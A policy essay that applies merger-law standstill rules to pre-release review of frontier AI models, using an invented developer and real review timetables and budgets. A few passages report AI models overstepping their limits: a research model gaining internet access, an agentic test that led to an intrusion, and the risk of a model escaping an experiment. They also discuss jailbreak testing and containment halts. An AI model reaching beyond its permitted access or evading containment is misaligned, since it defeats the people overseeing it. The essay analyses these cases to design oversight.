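A test based on compute gives the worst result here. Marlow would have to file for the harmless Tern 1.1 but not for Tern Mini, which is dangerous and impossible to recall. The FRONTIER Act wording also doesn't cover Tern Mini, because a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model and so cannot be a modified frontier model. Anthropic's proposal defines a covered developer but not exactly which of the developer's models are covered, so Marlow could argue either way.

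A legislator could borrow an idea from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and also cover any model trained largely on a covered model's answers. This would cover Tern Mini without lowering the compute threshold for everyone.

For Tern 1.1, Marlow could send just a one-page notice describing the change, with test results, and release the update unless the authority asked for a full filing within a few working days. Tern 1.5 would need the full filing because its hacking ability had risen materially since the last review. If Marlow later decided to publish the weights of Tern 1, it would have to file for that model again, even without retraining it.

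## Defining what a developer may not do while it waits

Suppose the law requires Marlow, the invented developer, to notify the regulator of Tern 1.5, its model that can write working cyberattacks. The law must also define what Marlow may not do until the review ends. A ban on "release" would leave open whether Marlow could lend the model to 20 customers for a trial or let its own engineers write software with it. Merging companies have tried many similar borderline steps, and courts have ruled on several.

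### Ernst & Young and the change-of-control test

The leading European case concerns KPMG's Danish accounting firm, an independent business that belonged to the KPMG network through a cooperation agreement. On 18 November 2013 the firm agreed to merge with Ernst & Young (EY) and, the same day, gave notice to end the cooperation agreement, according to Mondaq's *To control or not to control, that is the question*. The Danish Competition Council approved the merger in May 2014 but found that the firms had broken the standstill by giving notice before the approval.

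The notice had consequences. Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ provides guidance on gun jumping in Danish EY KPMG merger* reports that KPMG International announced it would stay in Denmark and that several clients moved to it. If the council had blocked the merger, the Danish firm might have been left with no international network.

A Danish court asked the EU's Court of Justice what counts as implementing a merger. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018, in a judgment reproduced in Lexxion's *2018:371 Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet*, that a step counts only if it contributes, "in whole or in part, in fact or in law", to a change in control of the target. It indicated that ending the cooperation agreement did not meet this test, whatever its effect on the market. EY had no more power over the Danish firm after the notice than before it. Cleary Gottlieb traces this reasoning to the EU Merger Regulation,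 which defines a merger as a lasting change of control, and control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company.

Freshfields' *EY / KPMG* welcomed the ruling because it cut back a much wider reading of the standstill. The drawback is that companies may take some steps they cannot easily reverse, provided that nobody gains control. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the EU Merger Regulation prohibition on gun-jumping* (2018) notes that the Danish firm was independent throughout, whereas most targets have a parent company, so the ruling does not settle whether a seller may give up control before the buyer gains it.

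### Altice and the right to veto

Altice, a telecoms group based in the Netherlands, agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal from the Brazilian operator Oi. It notified the European Commission in February 2015, and the Commission cleared the purchase in April on condition that Altice sell two Portuguese subsidiaries. Altice announced the transfer of the shares in June, so it had formally waited. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c. Commission européenne* (2023), the Commission had learned from the press that executives of the two companies had met before clearance, and it began asking questions.

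The purchase agreement required Oi to get Altice's consent for many decisions at PT Portugal before the sale went through. IEU Monitoring mentions a veto over appointments. LexBlog reports that Altice's consent was required for a broad range of contracts above €1 million, which is not much for a national telecoms operator. The European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2018) records that representatives of 13 member states agreed with the Commission that the agreement went beyond what was necessary to preserve the value of the business.

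The Commission also found seven instances in which Altice had exercised decisive influence over PT Portugal in practice, some of them before notification. In one, according to JD Supra, Altice told PT Portugal how to run a marketing campaign. Altice also obtained detailed performance figures and information about future prices, without a clean team to keep them from its managers.

Altice argued on appeal that only the transfer of shares could implement the merger, and that a contract lasting less than five months could not produce a lasting change of control. It also denied having real vetoes, because if the seller ignored its objections, Altice could only claim compensation. Advocate General Collins (2023), in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*, advised the court to reject all these arguments. A buyer can gain decisive influence through a contract, and a step that contributes to a lasting change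 need not itself last. Altice's contractual control ran for four months and 11 days and then led directly to ownership. The seller's agreement to ask for Altice's consent was enough to make the vetoes real.

The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's broad view of gun-jumping in November 2023, as White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* reports, though two appeals reduced the fines to about €115 million. According to JD Supra, a veto right can breach the standstill even if the buyer never uses it. This rule is strict but practical, because an authority can read a contract much more easily than it can prove that a phone call changed a marketing campaign.

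The Commission treated the exchange of information as evidence of Altice's influence, not as a breach in itself. According to the National Law Review, the EU's General Court held that the need to preserve PT Portugal's value did not justify the exchange. Altice had received advice that its conduct might amount to gun-jumping. When it argued that companies normally do this before closing, Collins called the suggestion "worrying".

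### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

The test in American law is who has "beneficial ownership" of the target, roughly the powers and risks of an owner. A buyer can acquire it before paying for any shares. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice sued three oil producers on this basis (*Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief*, 2025). The producers agreed to pay about $5.7 million without admitting the allegations.

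According to the complaint, XCL and Verdun, which shared management, agreed on 26 July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. EP competed with XCL in Utah and with Verdun in Texas. The contract required EP to get a buyer's approval before starting any operation expected to cost more than $250,000, even in the ordinary course of business. Oil producers often spend that much on routine work such as extending a drilling-rig contract. EP also asked for approval to hire field workers and to buy smaller items such as gauges.

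On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm an instruction to "Shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". ("Fracs" are fracking operations to bring new wells into production.) The executive warned that EP would be unable to deliver all the oil it had already sold, and XCL accepted the consequences. The work stopped for about three weeks. EP ran short of oil in September and October, when supplies were tight across the United States. XCL helped supply EP's customers, some of whom began contacting XCL directly. In Texas, Verdun noticed that some of EP's contracts had below-market prices, and EP raised them on Verdun's instruction. EP also sent both buyers' managers daily reports on its production and sales.

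XCL let EP resume drilling in mid-August, after the companies realised that the Federal Trade Commission would investigate the deal. The Justice Department still counted 94 days of violation, from the signing until 27 October, because EP needed approval for ordinary decisions until the companies amended the contract. The FTC later made the companies sell all of EP's Utah operations, including the wells XCL had been directing, to another producer.

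### Vivendi and informal influence

The Commission's case against the French media group Vivendi may depend more on informal influence than the Altice and XCL cases, where the authorities could start from a written contract. Vivendi notified its purchase of Lagardère, another French media company, in October 2022 and got conditional clearance in June 2023. The Commission opened a gun-jumping investigation the next month, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU General Court confirms antitrust information-gathering powers may extend to personal information*. The investigation seems to cover editorial decisions, programme scheduling and hiring, according to Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026).

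The European Commission sent Vivendi formal charges in July 2025. *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Vivendi* sets out the preliminary view that Vivendi broke the duties to notify and to wait, as well as conditions of the clearance. The companies challenged the Commission's demands for documents, but the General Court dismissed both cases on 3 June 2026. Vivendi has said it will appeal.

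*Vivendi gets fresh EU charges in Lagardère gun-jumping probe* (Comte, Hirst and Boyce, 2026) reported that the Commission sent a second set of charges with "new significant evidence" in early July 2026. The alleged infringement was largely the same. Vivendi could then ask for a closed hearing before the Commission decided the case (Euronext, 2026). Covering informal influence closes an obvious loophole, but the Commission was still adding evidence three years after it opened the investigation.

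### What merging companies may do while they wait

The oil settlement lists lawful and unlawful preparations for a merger. Under the US Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), a seller may promise to keep running its business in the ordinary way and to avoid anything that would seriously reduce its value. It may not agree to seek the buyer's approval for ordinary decisions, or to delay ordinary sales or development. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that most merger agreements contain such permitted promises.

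Halden, the compressor maker, could therefore ask for a veto over the sale of Corvo's main factory but not over a €20,000 repair. For decisions between these two extremes, the answer depends on the size of the business and what it normally spends.

The settlement also lets the companies share confidential information for due diligence and for planning how to combine. A competition lawyer must supervise the exchange, and the recipients must agree to use the information only for these purposes and to destroy it if the deal fails. Nobody directly responsible for pricing, marketing or selling a competing product may see it. For example, Halden could give Corvo's price list to a clean team of outside accountants, who might report that joint purchasing would save 4% without revealing what any customer pays.

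### A test for AI models

In merger law, the test is who can direct the target's business. For a model, the nearest equivalent is who can use it. Until clearance is granted, a statute could prohibit a developer from enabling anyone outside a permitted group to obtain the model's answers or actions on request, and from letting a copy of the weights leave the developer's control.

The merger cases help to apply this wording. Suppose Marlow files for Tern 1.5 on 1 March and gets clearance on 31 March:

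- Marlow announces the model on 5 March and signs contracts that start only after clearance. Some customers cancel a competitor's service in anticipation. This is lawful preparation, like the notice to KPMG, because no customer can use the model yet.
- Marlow stores encrypted weights on a cloud company's servers and keeps the keys. This is also preparation.
- Marlow gives a bank a working account on 10 March, but the bank first uses it in April. Marlow breaks the rule on 10 March, because the ability to use the model is enough, just as the power to veto was enough in Altice's case.
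- A Marlow salesperson types in the bank's questions and emails back the answers. This is a breach even though the bank has no account and no contract.
- Marlow publishes a software fix written by Tern 1.5. This should be lawful, because nobody outside the company set the task. If Marlow sold fixes to order, its customers would in effect be using the model.

The Ernst & Young test has a serious gap when applied to AI, because it depends on control passing to somebody else and a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. The amount of access is also a weaker guide to harm than it is in mergers. A buyer with slight influence over a competitor usually does little damage, but one malicious user with an ordinary account may do a great deal. A legislator therefore has to decide, for each stage from training to publication, who may use the model and what it may connect to.

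### Training and use inside the developer

Marlow will probably want to continue training Tern 1.5 after it files. The main risk is that reviewers test one version and the public gets another. The law should still allow training, because reviewers may find faults that only more training can fix. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier while the government kept Fable 5 offline. The law could require Marlow to keep an exact copy of the version it filed, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The authority could use the hash to check that Marlow releases the reviewed version. To release a later version, Marlow would have to explain the changes and, if they were material, allow more tests.

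Training itself can also be dangerous. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Containment rules like these suit training better than a waiting period does because they apply from the start, regardless of when the developer files.

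Internal research is harder to classify. Researchers have to run a model to learn what it can do, including anything dangerous. The risk depends largely on what the model can access. A model that answers questions on an isolated computer can do little damage directly, but one that can browse the web, use passwords and run programs for hours can do much more. The July intrusion into Hugging Face came from this kind of test. A workable rule would permit research in a contained environment, with limited permissions and a record of what the model did.

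Opening a model to all staff adds a different kind of risk because the model starts to do the company's ordinary work, which might include reading email, handling customer data or editing the code of products already on sale. Thieves have more accounts to target, and a subtle fault in code the model writes could reach customers who have never used it. The company also comes to depend on the model, so an order to stop using it becomes more disruptive. For much the same reason, merger law keeps companies from combining their factories before clearance.

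OpenAI already treats staff use as a separate stage, requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, so they are not equivalent to merger clearance. But they suggest that a large developer can identify when a model changes from an experiment into a working tool, and a legislator could require notification at that point.

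For a notified model above the danger level, the law should probably forbid general staff use until the authority clears it. A named group could keep working with the model, much like a clean team in a merger. Marlow would list the members and their reasons for access, and would withdraw that access if the authority refused clearance. The law could base the boundary on whether the model can change live products, handle customer data or act on outside systems. A limit on the number of employees would not work, because in a 30-person company the research group may be nearly everyone.

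### Access outside the developer

Government testers need access to the model during the wait because the review depends on their tests. Their access adds some risk of theft, which is greater if the weights move to a government laboratory than if the testers work on the developer's computers. The law should exempt these testers from the ban and set security rules for any transfer of the weights. The exemption could also cover private testers working under the authority's supervision.

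An exemption for outside testers is hard to keep narrow. Under California's SB 53, giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. That is reasonable where deployment only triggers a public report. But under a standstill obligation, Marlow could call any early customer an evaluator, since every business that tries a new model is in some sense evaluating it. The exemption could require testers to look for specified dangers, report their findings to the authority and make no commercial use of the model's answers.

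Access for selected partners is a harder case, because it can reduce risk as well as add to it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

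A strict ban on outside access during a review would have kept Mythos Preview from these organisations, which wanted it for defence. In Commey's model, even a month's head start helps such defenders. But each partner also gives more employees access to the model, and any of them might misuse it or lose a password.

The law could allow partners access after an initial round of tests if the developer hosts the model and the partners use it for a stated defensive purpose. The developer would send the authority a list of partners, and the authority would have a few days to object. This would be less burdensome than approving customers one by one, as was done for GPT-5.6, but the developer should not be able to fill the list with ordinary customers.

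A limited public preview adds users the developer has not chosen and may be unable to identify. A cap of 10,000 accounts would reduce the scale of a fraud campaign but do little to stop one person seeking help with a pathogen. Developers can run a preview as the first stage of release after clearance, though some will argue that early users are part of the review because previews find faults that testers miss. In merger terms, a preview is a partial closing, and the Ernst & Young test covers steps that contribute only partly to a change of control.

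The ban should also apply when users do not know which model they are using. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a comparison website under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", letting the public use the model before its launch.

A workable rule has to forbid general access above all, because general access brings the most users and makes other businesses dependent on the model. Fable 5's customers discovered this dependence when Anthropic switched the model off. The wording should cover access through a search engine, a phone app or another company's service, whether or not users pay. Otherwise Marlow could keep Tern 1.5 off its own website while a partner offered it to millions of people.

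Open-weight release needs the firmest ban, because a developer cannot end the breach by closing accounts. The ban should also cover giving copies of the weights to selected outsiders, unless they work under the developer's control or keep the weights under security that the authority has approved. The LLaMA leak began with copies given to selected outsiders. A partner that needs the model only to test its own software can use a hosted version.

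### What existing definitions cover

The custody test in S. 5616 and S. 2938 fits the steps from selected partners upward fairly well, but it doesn't cover anything inside the company. It might also apply to government testers who work on their own premises. Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, so the word "custody" could also cause disputes. A model on rented machines is presumably still in the developer's custody if the developer controls access, but the drafters could add a sentence to make this clear.

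The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also cover development and internal use, but until an order is issued, a developer may use a model internally or release it.

The table shows which steps each text covers. The consequences are notice and possible prohibition under S. 5616, participation in testing under S. 2938, a public report in California, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, and prior testing under the SAFE AI draft.

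| Step | S. 5616 and S. 2938 | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act orders | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | No | No | Yes | Only through limits on capability growth |
| Internal research | No | No | Yes | Depends on the meaning of internal deployment |
| Use by all staff | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government testers | Possibly | No, if mainly for evaluation | Depends on the order | Part of the required testing |
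| Selected partners | Yes | Yes, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Public preview or general access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act divides internal use differently. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, suggests that a developer's own model can count as being on the market when the developer builds it into a product. The recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that decides which customers get refunds might therefore count, but an engineer's private experiment would not. This boundary works well for harm to customers, but it would not cover a model that escapes during an experiment.

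### Whether internal use should wait

The simplest argument for covering internal use is that break-ins, sabotage and theft of the weights can all happen before launch, so a review tied to it may come too late.

Internal use can also speed up development of the next model. If Marlow had to wait only before release, it could use Tern 1.5 to build Tern 2 during the review, and then use Tern 2 to build Tern 3. By the time the authority cleared Tern 1.5, the company's most capable model might already be two generations ahead. A release-only rule also gives developers a reason to keep their best models to themselves, since they could get much of the benefit without a review. Amodei's proposed pause addresses this problem.

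The most practical objection to requiring a wait before all internal use is that internal use has no clear starting date. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and researchers may try each one. If Marlow saved a version every week and had to wait 30 days before running it, four newer versions would exist by the time anyone could examine the first. Researchers would find dangerous behaviour later than they do now, so the duty would obstruct the testing it was supposed to support.

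Outsiders would also find a breach harder to detect. A public launch is obvious, but officials would need access to a company's systems to know that 50 engineers had started using a model. Government evaluators on the premises, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, could help, but they would learn a great deal about unreleased technology, and spies or thieves might target them. Some legislators will object to officials supervising private research when no product is on sale.

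Merger law gives this objection limited support. It lets both companies continue their ordinary business during the review, and research is a large part of an AI developer's ordinary business. But merger authorities allow this because they want the companies to keep competing as before. Applying to buy Corvo does not make Halden's ordinary business more dangerous, whereas Marlow's research may become more dangerous with each new model.

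Covering internal use would probably cost more per day, because it slows research as well as sales. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait at $10 million a day broke even at a harm of $600 billion. If the daily cost rose to $30 million, the break-even harm would rise to $1.8 trillion. But the wider rule would also address more kinds of harm, and if that tripled the chance of a harm the review could address, the break-even harm would return to $600 billion. The wider rule will therefore appeal to people who expect most of the danger to arise inside AI companies, but not to those who worry mainly about malicious customers.

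A legislator could allow some internal uses and restrict others. Contained research could continue without a wait, under security rules and with reports to the authority. A developer would need clearance before letting staff generally use a model above the danger level, or giving a model substantial control over developing its successor. A researcher could still ask Tern 1.5 to fix an error in a training program, but Marlow could not let it design and start large training runs without a person approving each one.

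"Substantial control" would have to be defined by a number, much as merger agreements set spending limits above which the seller must ask the buyer. The number could be a limit on the computing cost of any experiment that the model may start unaided. The oil case shows the risk of setting a limit without knowing the business, because $250,000 was a small sum for a drilling company. An authority would need figures from several developers to learn which experiments are routine, and would have to update the limit as computing became cheaper.

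## Setting the length of the review and funding the reviewer

The restrictions on Marlow's use of Tern 1.5 harm the company more the longer they last, so the law needs a deadline as well as a list of forbidden acts. American and European merger law both divide the wait into a short first stage, which is enough for most deals, and a longer second stage for the few that worry the authority. In both systems, difficult cases take far longer than the statutory periods.

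### The American clock

Suppose Halden's purchase of Corvo also needs a filing in the United States, and both companies submit complete forms on 2 March. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, they must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the deal is a cash tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders) or a sale out of bankruptcy. The two agencies decide which of them will investigate, if either wants to. If neither does, Halden may complete the purchase after the 30 days end on 1 April.

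To keep the deal on hold, the investigating agency must issue a second request before the 30 days end. The wait then continues until both companies have "substantially complied", which usually means handing over a great many documents, plus data and written answers. The statute sets no deadline for this step. If Halden and Corvo finish on 1 September, another 30 days begin, and they may close after 1 October unless the agency has acted to stop them. By then they would have waited seven months, although the two statutory periods add up to only 60 days.

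Few deals receive a second request. In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions, and the agencies could issue a second request in 1,944 of them. The agencies opened initial investigations into 189 and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1% of the 1,944. Over the past ten years the rate has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. It rises with the size of the deal. None of the 61 deals worth $100 million to $150 million got a second request, but four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion did.

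An AI regulator could not expect to set aside as large a share of its cases after a first look as merger agencies do. Merger thresholds bring in about 2,000 deals a year, most of them harmless. Thresholds for frontier models would produce perhaps a few dozen filings, many of them for models that there is good reason to test. If an office with 20 filings a year reviewed the same share in depth as merger agencies do, it would carry out an in-depth review about once every two and a half years.

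### The European clock

According to Chambers, the first phase of an EU merger review lasts 25 working days, starting on the working day after the companies submit a complete notification. It is extended to 35 if a member state asks to take over the case or the companies offer remedies, such as selling a plant. By then, the Commission must clear the deal, decide that the EU's merger regulation doesn't cover it, or open a second phase. Only 3% of notified deals have gone to the second phase.

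The second phase lasts 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer remedies between working days 55 and 65. The companies can request up to 20 more days, and the Commission can add them if the companies agree. With all these extensions, the two phases come to 160 working days, or 32 weeks before counting public holidays. If a company misses the deadline in a formal demand for information, the Commission can also stop the clock until the answer arrives, however long that takes.

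The companies' defence takes up much of the second phase. At about working day 40, the Commission sends them a written statement of its objections, which it must do before it can prohibit the deal. The companies can then see the evidence, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. An AI regulator with the power to block a model would need to allow time for a similar defence, because a developer may be able to show that a test was faulty. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could have a shorter review period, since it would only make recommendations.

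In the EU, a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline, while the American agencies can still sue after theirs has passed. The Commission therefore has much more to lose by running late, and a strong reason to control the day the review period starts.

### Why reviews outlast the statutory periods

A first-phase EU case with remedies should take seven weeks. The *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) by Dechert, a law firm that tracks significant merger investigations, found that such cases averaged 11.9 months in 2025, counting from the announcement of the deal. The companies spent about ten of those months in talks with the Commission before formally filing.

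The law does not require these talks. But the Commission can reject a filing as incomplete, and the form can run to more than 1,000 pages in a complicated case. Companies therefore send drafts, answer questions and wait for officials to indicate that the filing looks complete. According to Chambers, the Commission does much of its work at this stage to avoid running out of time later. The strict deadline has moved some of the delay into these talks, which have no time limit.

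In the United States, companies often give the agency more time voluntarily. A buyer can withdraw its filing shortly before the 30-day waiting period ends and refile within two business days without paying again, which gives the agency another 30 days and may avoid a second request. Companies that get a second request commonly sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal until perhaps 60 or 90 days after they have complied. They have reason to agree because an agency short of time might sue.

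The table compares the statutory periods with Dechert's averages. The 2026 figures come from Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) and, for the EU's second phase, *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026).

| Type of case | Time in the statute | Average in 2025 | Average in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, significant investigation | 30 days, then compliance, then 30 days | 12.3 months | 9.9 months |
| EU, first phase with remedies | 35 working days | 11.9 months | 7.8 months (two cases) |
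| EU, second phase | 115 working days for both phases, before extensions | 15.5 months (two cases) | 14.1 months (one case) |

These averages overstate the authorities' share of the delay, because they include the time companies took to prepare their filings. They also leave out ordinary deals. Nearly 90% of the EU cases that ended in 2025 went through simplified procedures, which are much more predictable. In the two second-phase cases, talks before filing averaged 8.4 months and the formal review averaged 7.1 months. The Commission suspended the review deadline in both cases.

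The average American merger investigation in 2025 was the longest in the 15 years Dechert has kept records. One investigation, of Safran's purchase of a business from RTX, took more than 23 months. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), which also counts investigations that ended without an announcement, found an average of 9.1 months for the first half of 2026. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight months.

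Merger reviews may have become shorter recently partly because agencies ask companies for less material. Under a new Justice Department procedure, companies first hand over material on the points most likely to decide the case. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or carry on with a full review. It can still demand the rest of the material. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026) credits such targeted requests, together with early terminations, with shortening American reviews in the third quarter.

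Delay can also help end a deal. The eye-care company Alcon gave up its $365 million purchase of LENSAR in March 2026, nearly a year after announcing it, and blamed the delay and cost of the FTC's review. McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot Archives* adds that the FTC appeared ready to sue, so a faster review might not have saved the deal.

An AI law that copied only the 30 days or the 25 working days would probably produce the same informal delays. To avoid them, the law could give the regulator five working days to list anything missing from a filing, and treat the filing as complete if the regulator did not respond. The review period should start when testers have working access to the model, because a developer could otherwise use up the time by supplying a connection that kept failing. If access later failed, the review period would pause until the developer restored access.

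Talks before filing would do less harm in AI than in mergers, because Marlow could hold them while still training the model. They would become a problem if officials refused to accept a finished model for review until the talks ended.

Timing agreements would depend on the regulator's other powers. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was rather like a timing agreement, since the company accepted a delay when it had reason to fear something worse. The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release, so it would have little to offer a developer in return for waiting another two weeks.

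### Ending the wait early

American agencies can also end the first waiting period before the 30 days are up if they have seen enough to know they won't object. Lawyers call this early termination, and the agencies must publish each decision to grant it (Federal Register, 2026). From 2016 to 2020, they granted between 73% and 80% of requests.

The agencies suspended early terminations in February 2021. Between October 2021 and September 2024, companies made 2,983 requests, and the agencies granted eight. Thousands of deals that probably raised no concerns had to wait the full period. The second Trump administration resumed early terminations in March 2025, and the agencies granted 265 of 911 requests for that fiscal year, or 29%. That figure somewhat understates how often requests are granted under current policy, because the suspension was still in force for the first five months of the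 fiscal year.

According to Dechert, the agencies ended the wait early in 18% of reported deals in 2025 and 35% in the first three months of 2026, compared with 50% to 64% from 2015 to 2020. Dechert calculates these shares from all reported deals, including those whose parties did not request early termination.

Some merging companies prefer to wait out the full review period. Bloomberg Government's *Dealmakers Welcome Speedier Review of Some M&A Transactions* points out that the published notice of early clearance names the parties, which would reveal a deal they want to keep private. AI developers would have a similar worry, because competitors who saw a notice that Marlow's new model had been cleared would expect a launch. The AI regulator could tell Marlow privately and publish the decision after the release.

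Early clearance would suit models that cross the compute threshold but turn out to be weak at everything dangerous, and it would free testers for harder cases. The four-year suspension suggests that the law should not leave the decision entirely to the regulator. If a model scored below a set level on every required test, the wait could end after, say, ten days unless the regulator gave a written reason to continue.

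### One release on several timetables

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, 153 days later. The two phases of EU merger review total 115 working days, or 161 calendar days if there are no public holidays. If Anthropic had filed Fable 5 for review on 9 June instead of launching it, and the review had gone through both phases, it could have released the model on 17 November, eight days after it actually launched Fable 5.2.

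The table applies other timetables to the same filing. In the row for S. 5616, the 90 days and the five more for announcing the result come from the U.S. Senate text. The row assumes acceptance on the day of filing and adds a duty to wait, which that text lacks. The last column shows when Anthropic would have had to file to keep its launch date of 9 June.

| Timetable | End of the wait if filed on 9 June | Time before or after Fable 5.2's launch | Filing date needed for a 9 June launch |
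|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 July 2026 | 123 days before | 10 May 2026 |
| EU, first phase only | 14 July 2026 | 118 days before | 5 May 2026 |
| S. 5616, 90 days plus five | 12 September 2026 | 58 days before | 6 March 2026 |
| EU, both phases | 17 November 2026 | 8 days after | 30 December 2025 |
| EU, with every fixed extension | 19 January 2027 | 71 days after | 28 October 2025 |

A 30-day wait would have fitted Anthropic's existing practice, because government and private testers were examining Fable 5 in the weeks before launch. The S. 5616 timetable would have required the company to file in early March, a month before it gave selected organisations its earlier Mythos Preview model, and the full EU timetable would have required filing at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably did not have a finished version of Fable 5 to submit by then, and a review of an unfinished one would have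 needed repeating.

Fable 5 would not have been out of date at launch, although the table makes it look that way, because Fable 5.2 would have had to wait too. If Anthropic had filed Fable 5.2 on 9 November under the full EU timetable, it could have launched it on 19 April 2027, still 153 days after Fable 5. The long review would mainly have kept the public about five months behind the developer's own staff, which is another reason to restrict internal use during the review.

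Overlapping reviews would also strain the regulator. Under the full EU timetable, it would still have been reviewing Fable 5 when Fable 5.2 arrived, and other developers would have submitted models too. If a review took 9.9 months, the recent American average for a significant merger investigation, Anthropic could have had nearly two more such models ready before the first review ended.

The calendar supports a review of about 30 days for most models, with a second stage only for those that the first tests show to be dangerous. Developers could probably plan around a second stage of about 60 more days, but not much longer. S. 5616 would add another 90 days if a developer asked the office to reconsider a prohibited model. A developer that received a prohibition on 12 September and requested a new review the same day might not get an answer until mid-December.

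### Whether the reviewer could finish

The American testing body, CAISI, has very little money for this work. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a government loan. A letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also puts the money from Congress at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for the standards institute that houses CAISI.

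IFP estimates that even a "limited" CAISI, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, thinks it likely needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

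At an assumed cost of $350,000 a year per expert, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, $26 million for 74 and $100 million for 286, with nothing left for computers. The assumed cost is probably low for people who could work at an AI company. Khan thinks computing power is the smaller expense, because running a model costs much less than training one. The larger costs are specialists, whom AI companies can pay more, and secure computers for classified work.

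S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million and allowed its office to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Other agencies would have lent it staff for at least a year. That might have been enough, because the office's task was lighter. Developers would have run the required tests themselves, and the office would have marked the results against a standard rubric. It could have asked for more material, but the bill did not require it to test the model itself. This arrangement saves time and money, but it relies on developers to search thoroughly for problems that could block the release of their own products.

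In 2023 the British government gave the task force that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million. That was more than ten times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, although the British money was meant to last longer than a year. A waiting law could let the American regulator use the British institute's results instead of repeating the same tests, but the regulator would still have to make its own decision.

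The best evidence on testing times comes from the summer of 2026, when the government took about six weeks to approve GPT-5.6. A 30-day review period that started when officials first saw the model would have ended around the time of the limited launch. OpenAI could then have released the model to everyone while CAISI was still testing it. It took less than three weeks for Anthropic to build its new classifier for Fable 5 and for CAISI to test it, but checking one safeguard is a much smaller job than testing a new model for every major risk.

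Political attention probably sped up the Fable 5 case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models. A developer without that support might have waited longer.

In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation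 and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a statutory basis and a slightly larger budget. Transformer argues that this would help protect it from political influence and might attract more talent. But the bill would mostly preserve what CAISI does now, and reviewing every frontier release against a deadline would be a much larger job.

### What a few weeks of testing can show

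Testers can learn some things about a new model in a few days. They can give it a set of hacking exercises or biology questions and compare its scores with those of models they have already reviewed. If it completes an attack that no earlier model could, they know it needs a closer look.

A low score is less informative, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or given the model the right tools. Some questions also take longer to answer, and more money or staff would not speed up the work much. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit two groups, give the model to one, and let both work for weeks. The regulator could run such trials on the developer's earlier models, then use the waiting period to check how much more capable the new one is.

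Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)^n,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 failed attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.03%. That sounds reassuring, but at that rate a million attempts by the public could still succeed 300 times. Ten times as much testing would reduce the number to 30.

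The situation is worse than it appears under the formula, because attackers invent new attempts rather than repeating the testers', and they share the ones that work. The testing before Fable 5's launch missed the jailbreak that Amazon found, and a 90-day review might have missed it too.

The first weeks of testing probably find most of what a review can find, and each further week adds less. But more time is useful when a model fails an early test, because the testers then know what to investigate and the developer has something to repair.

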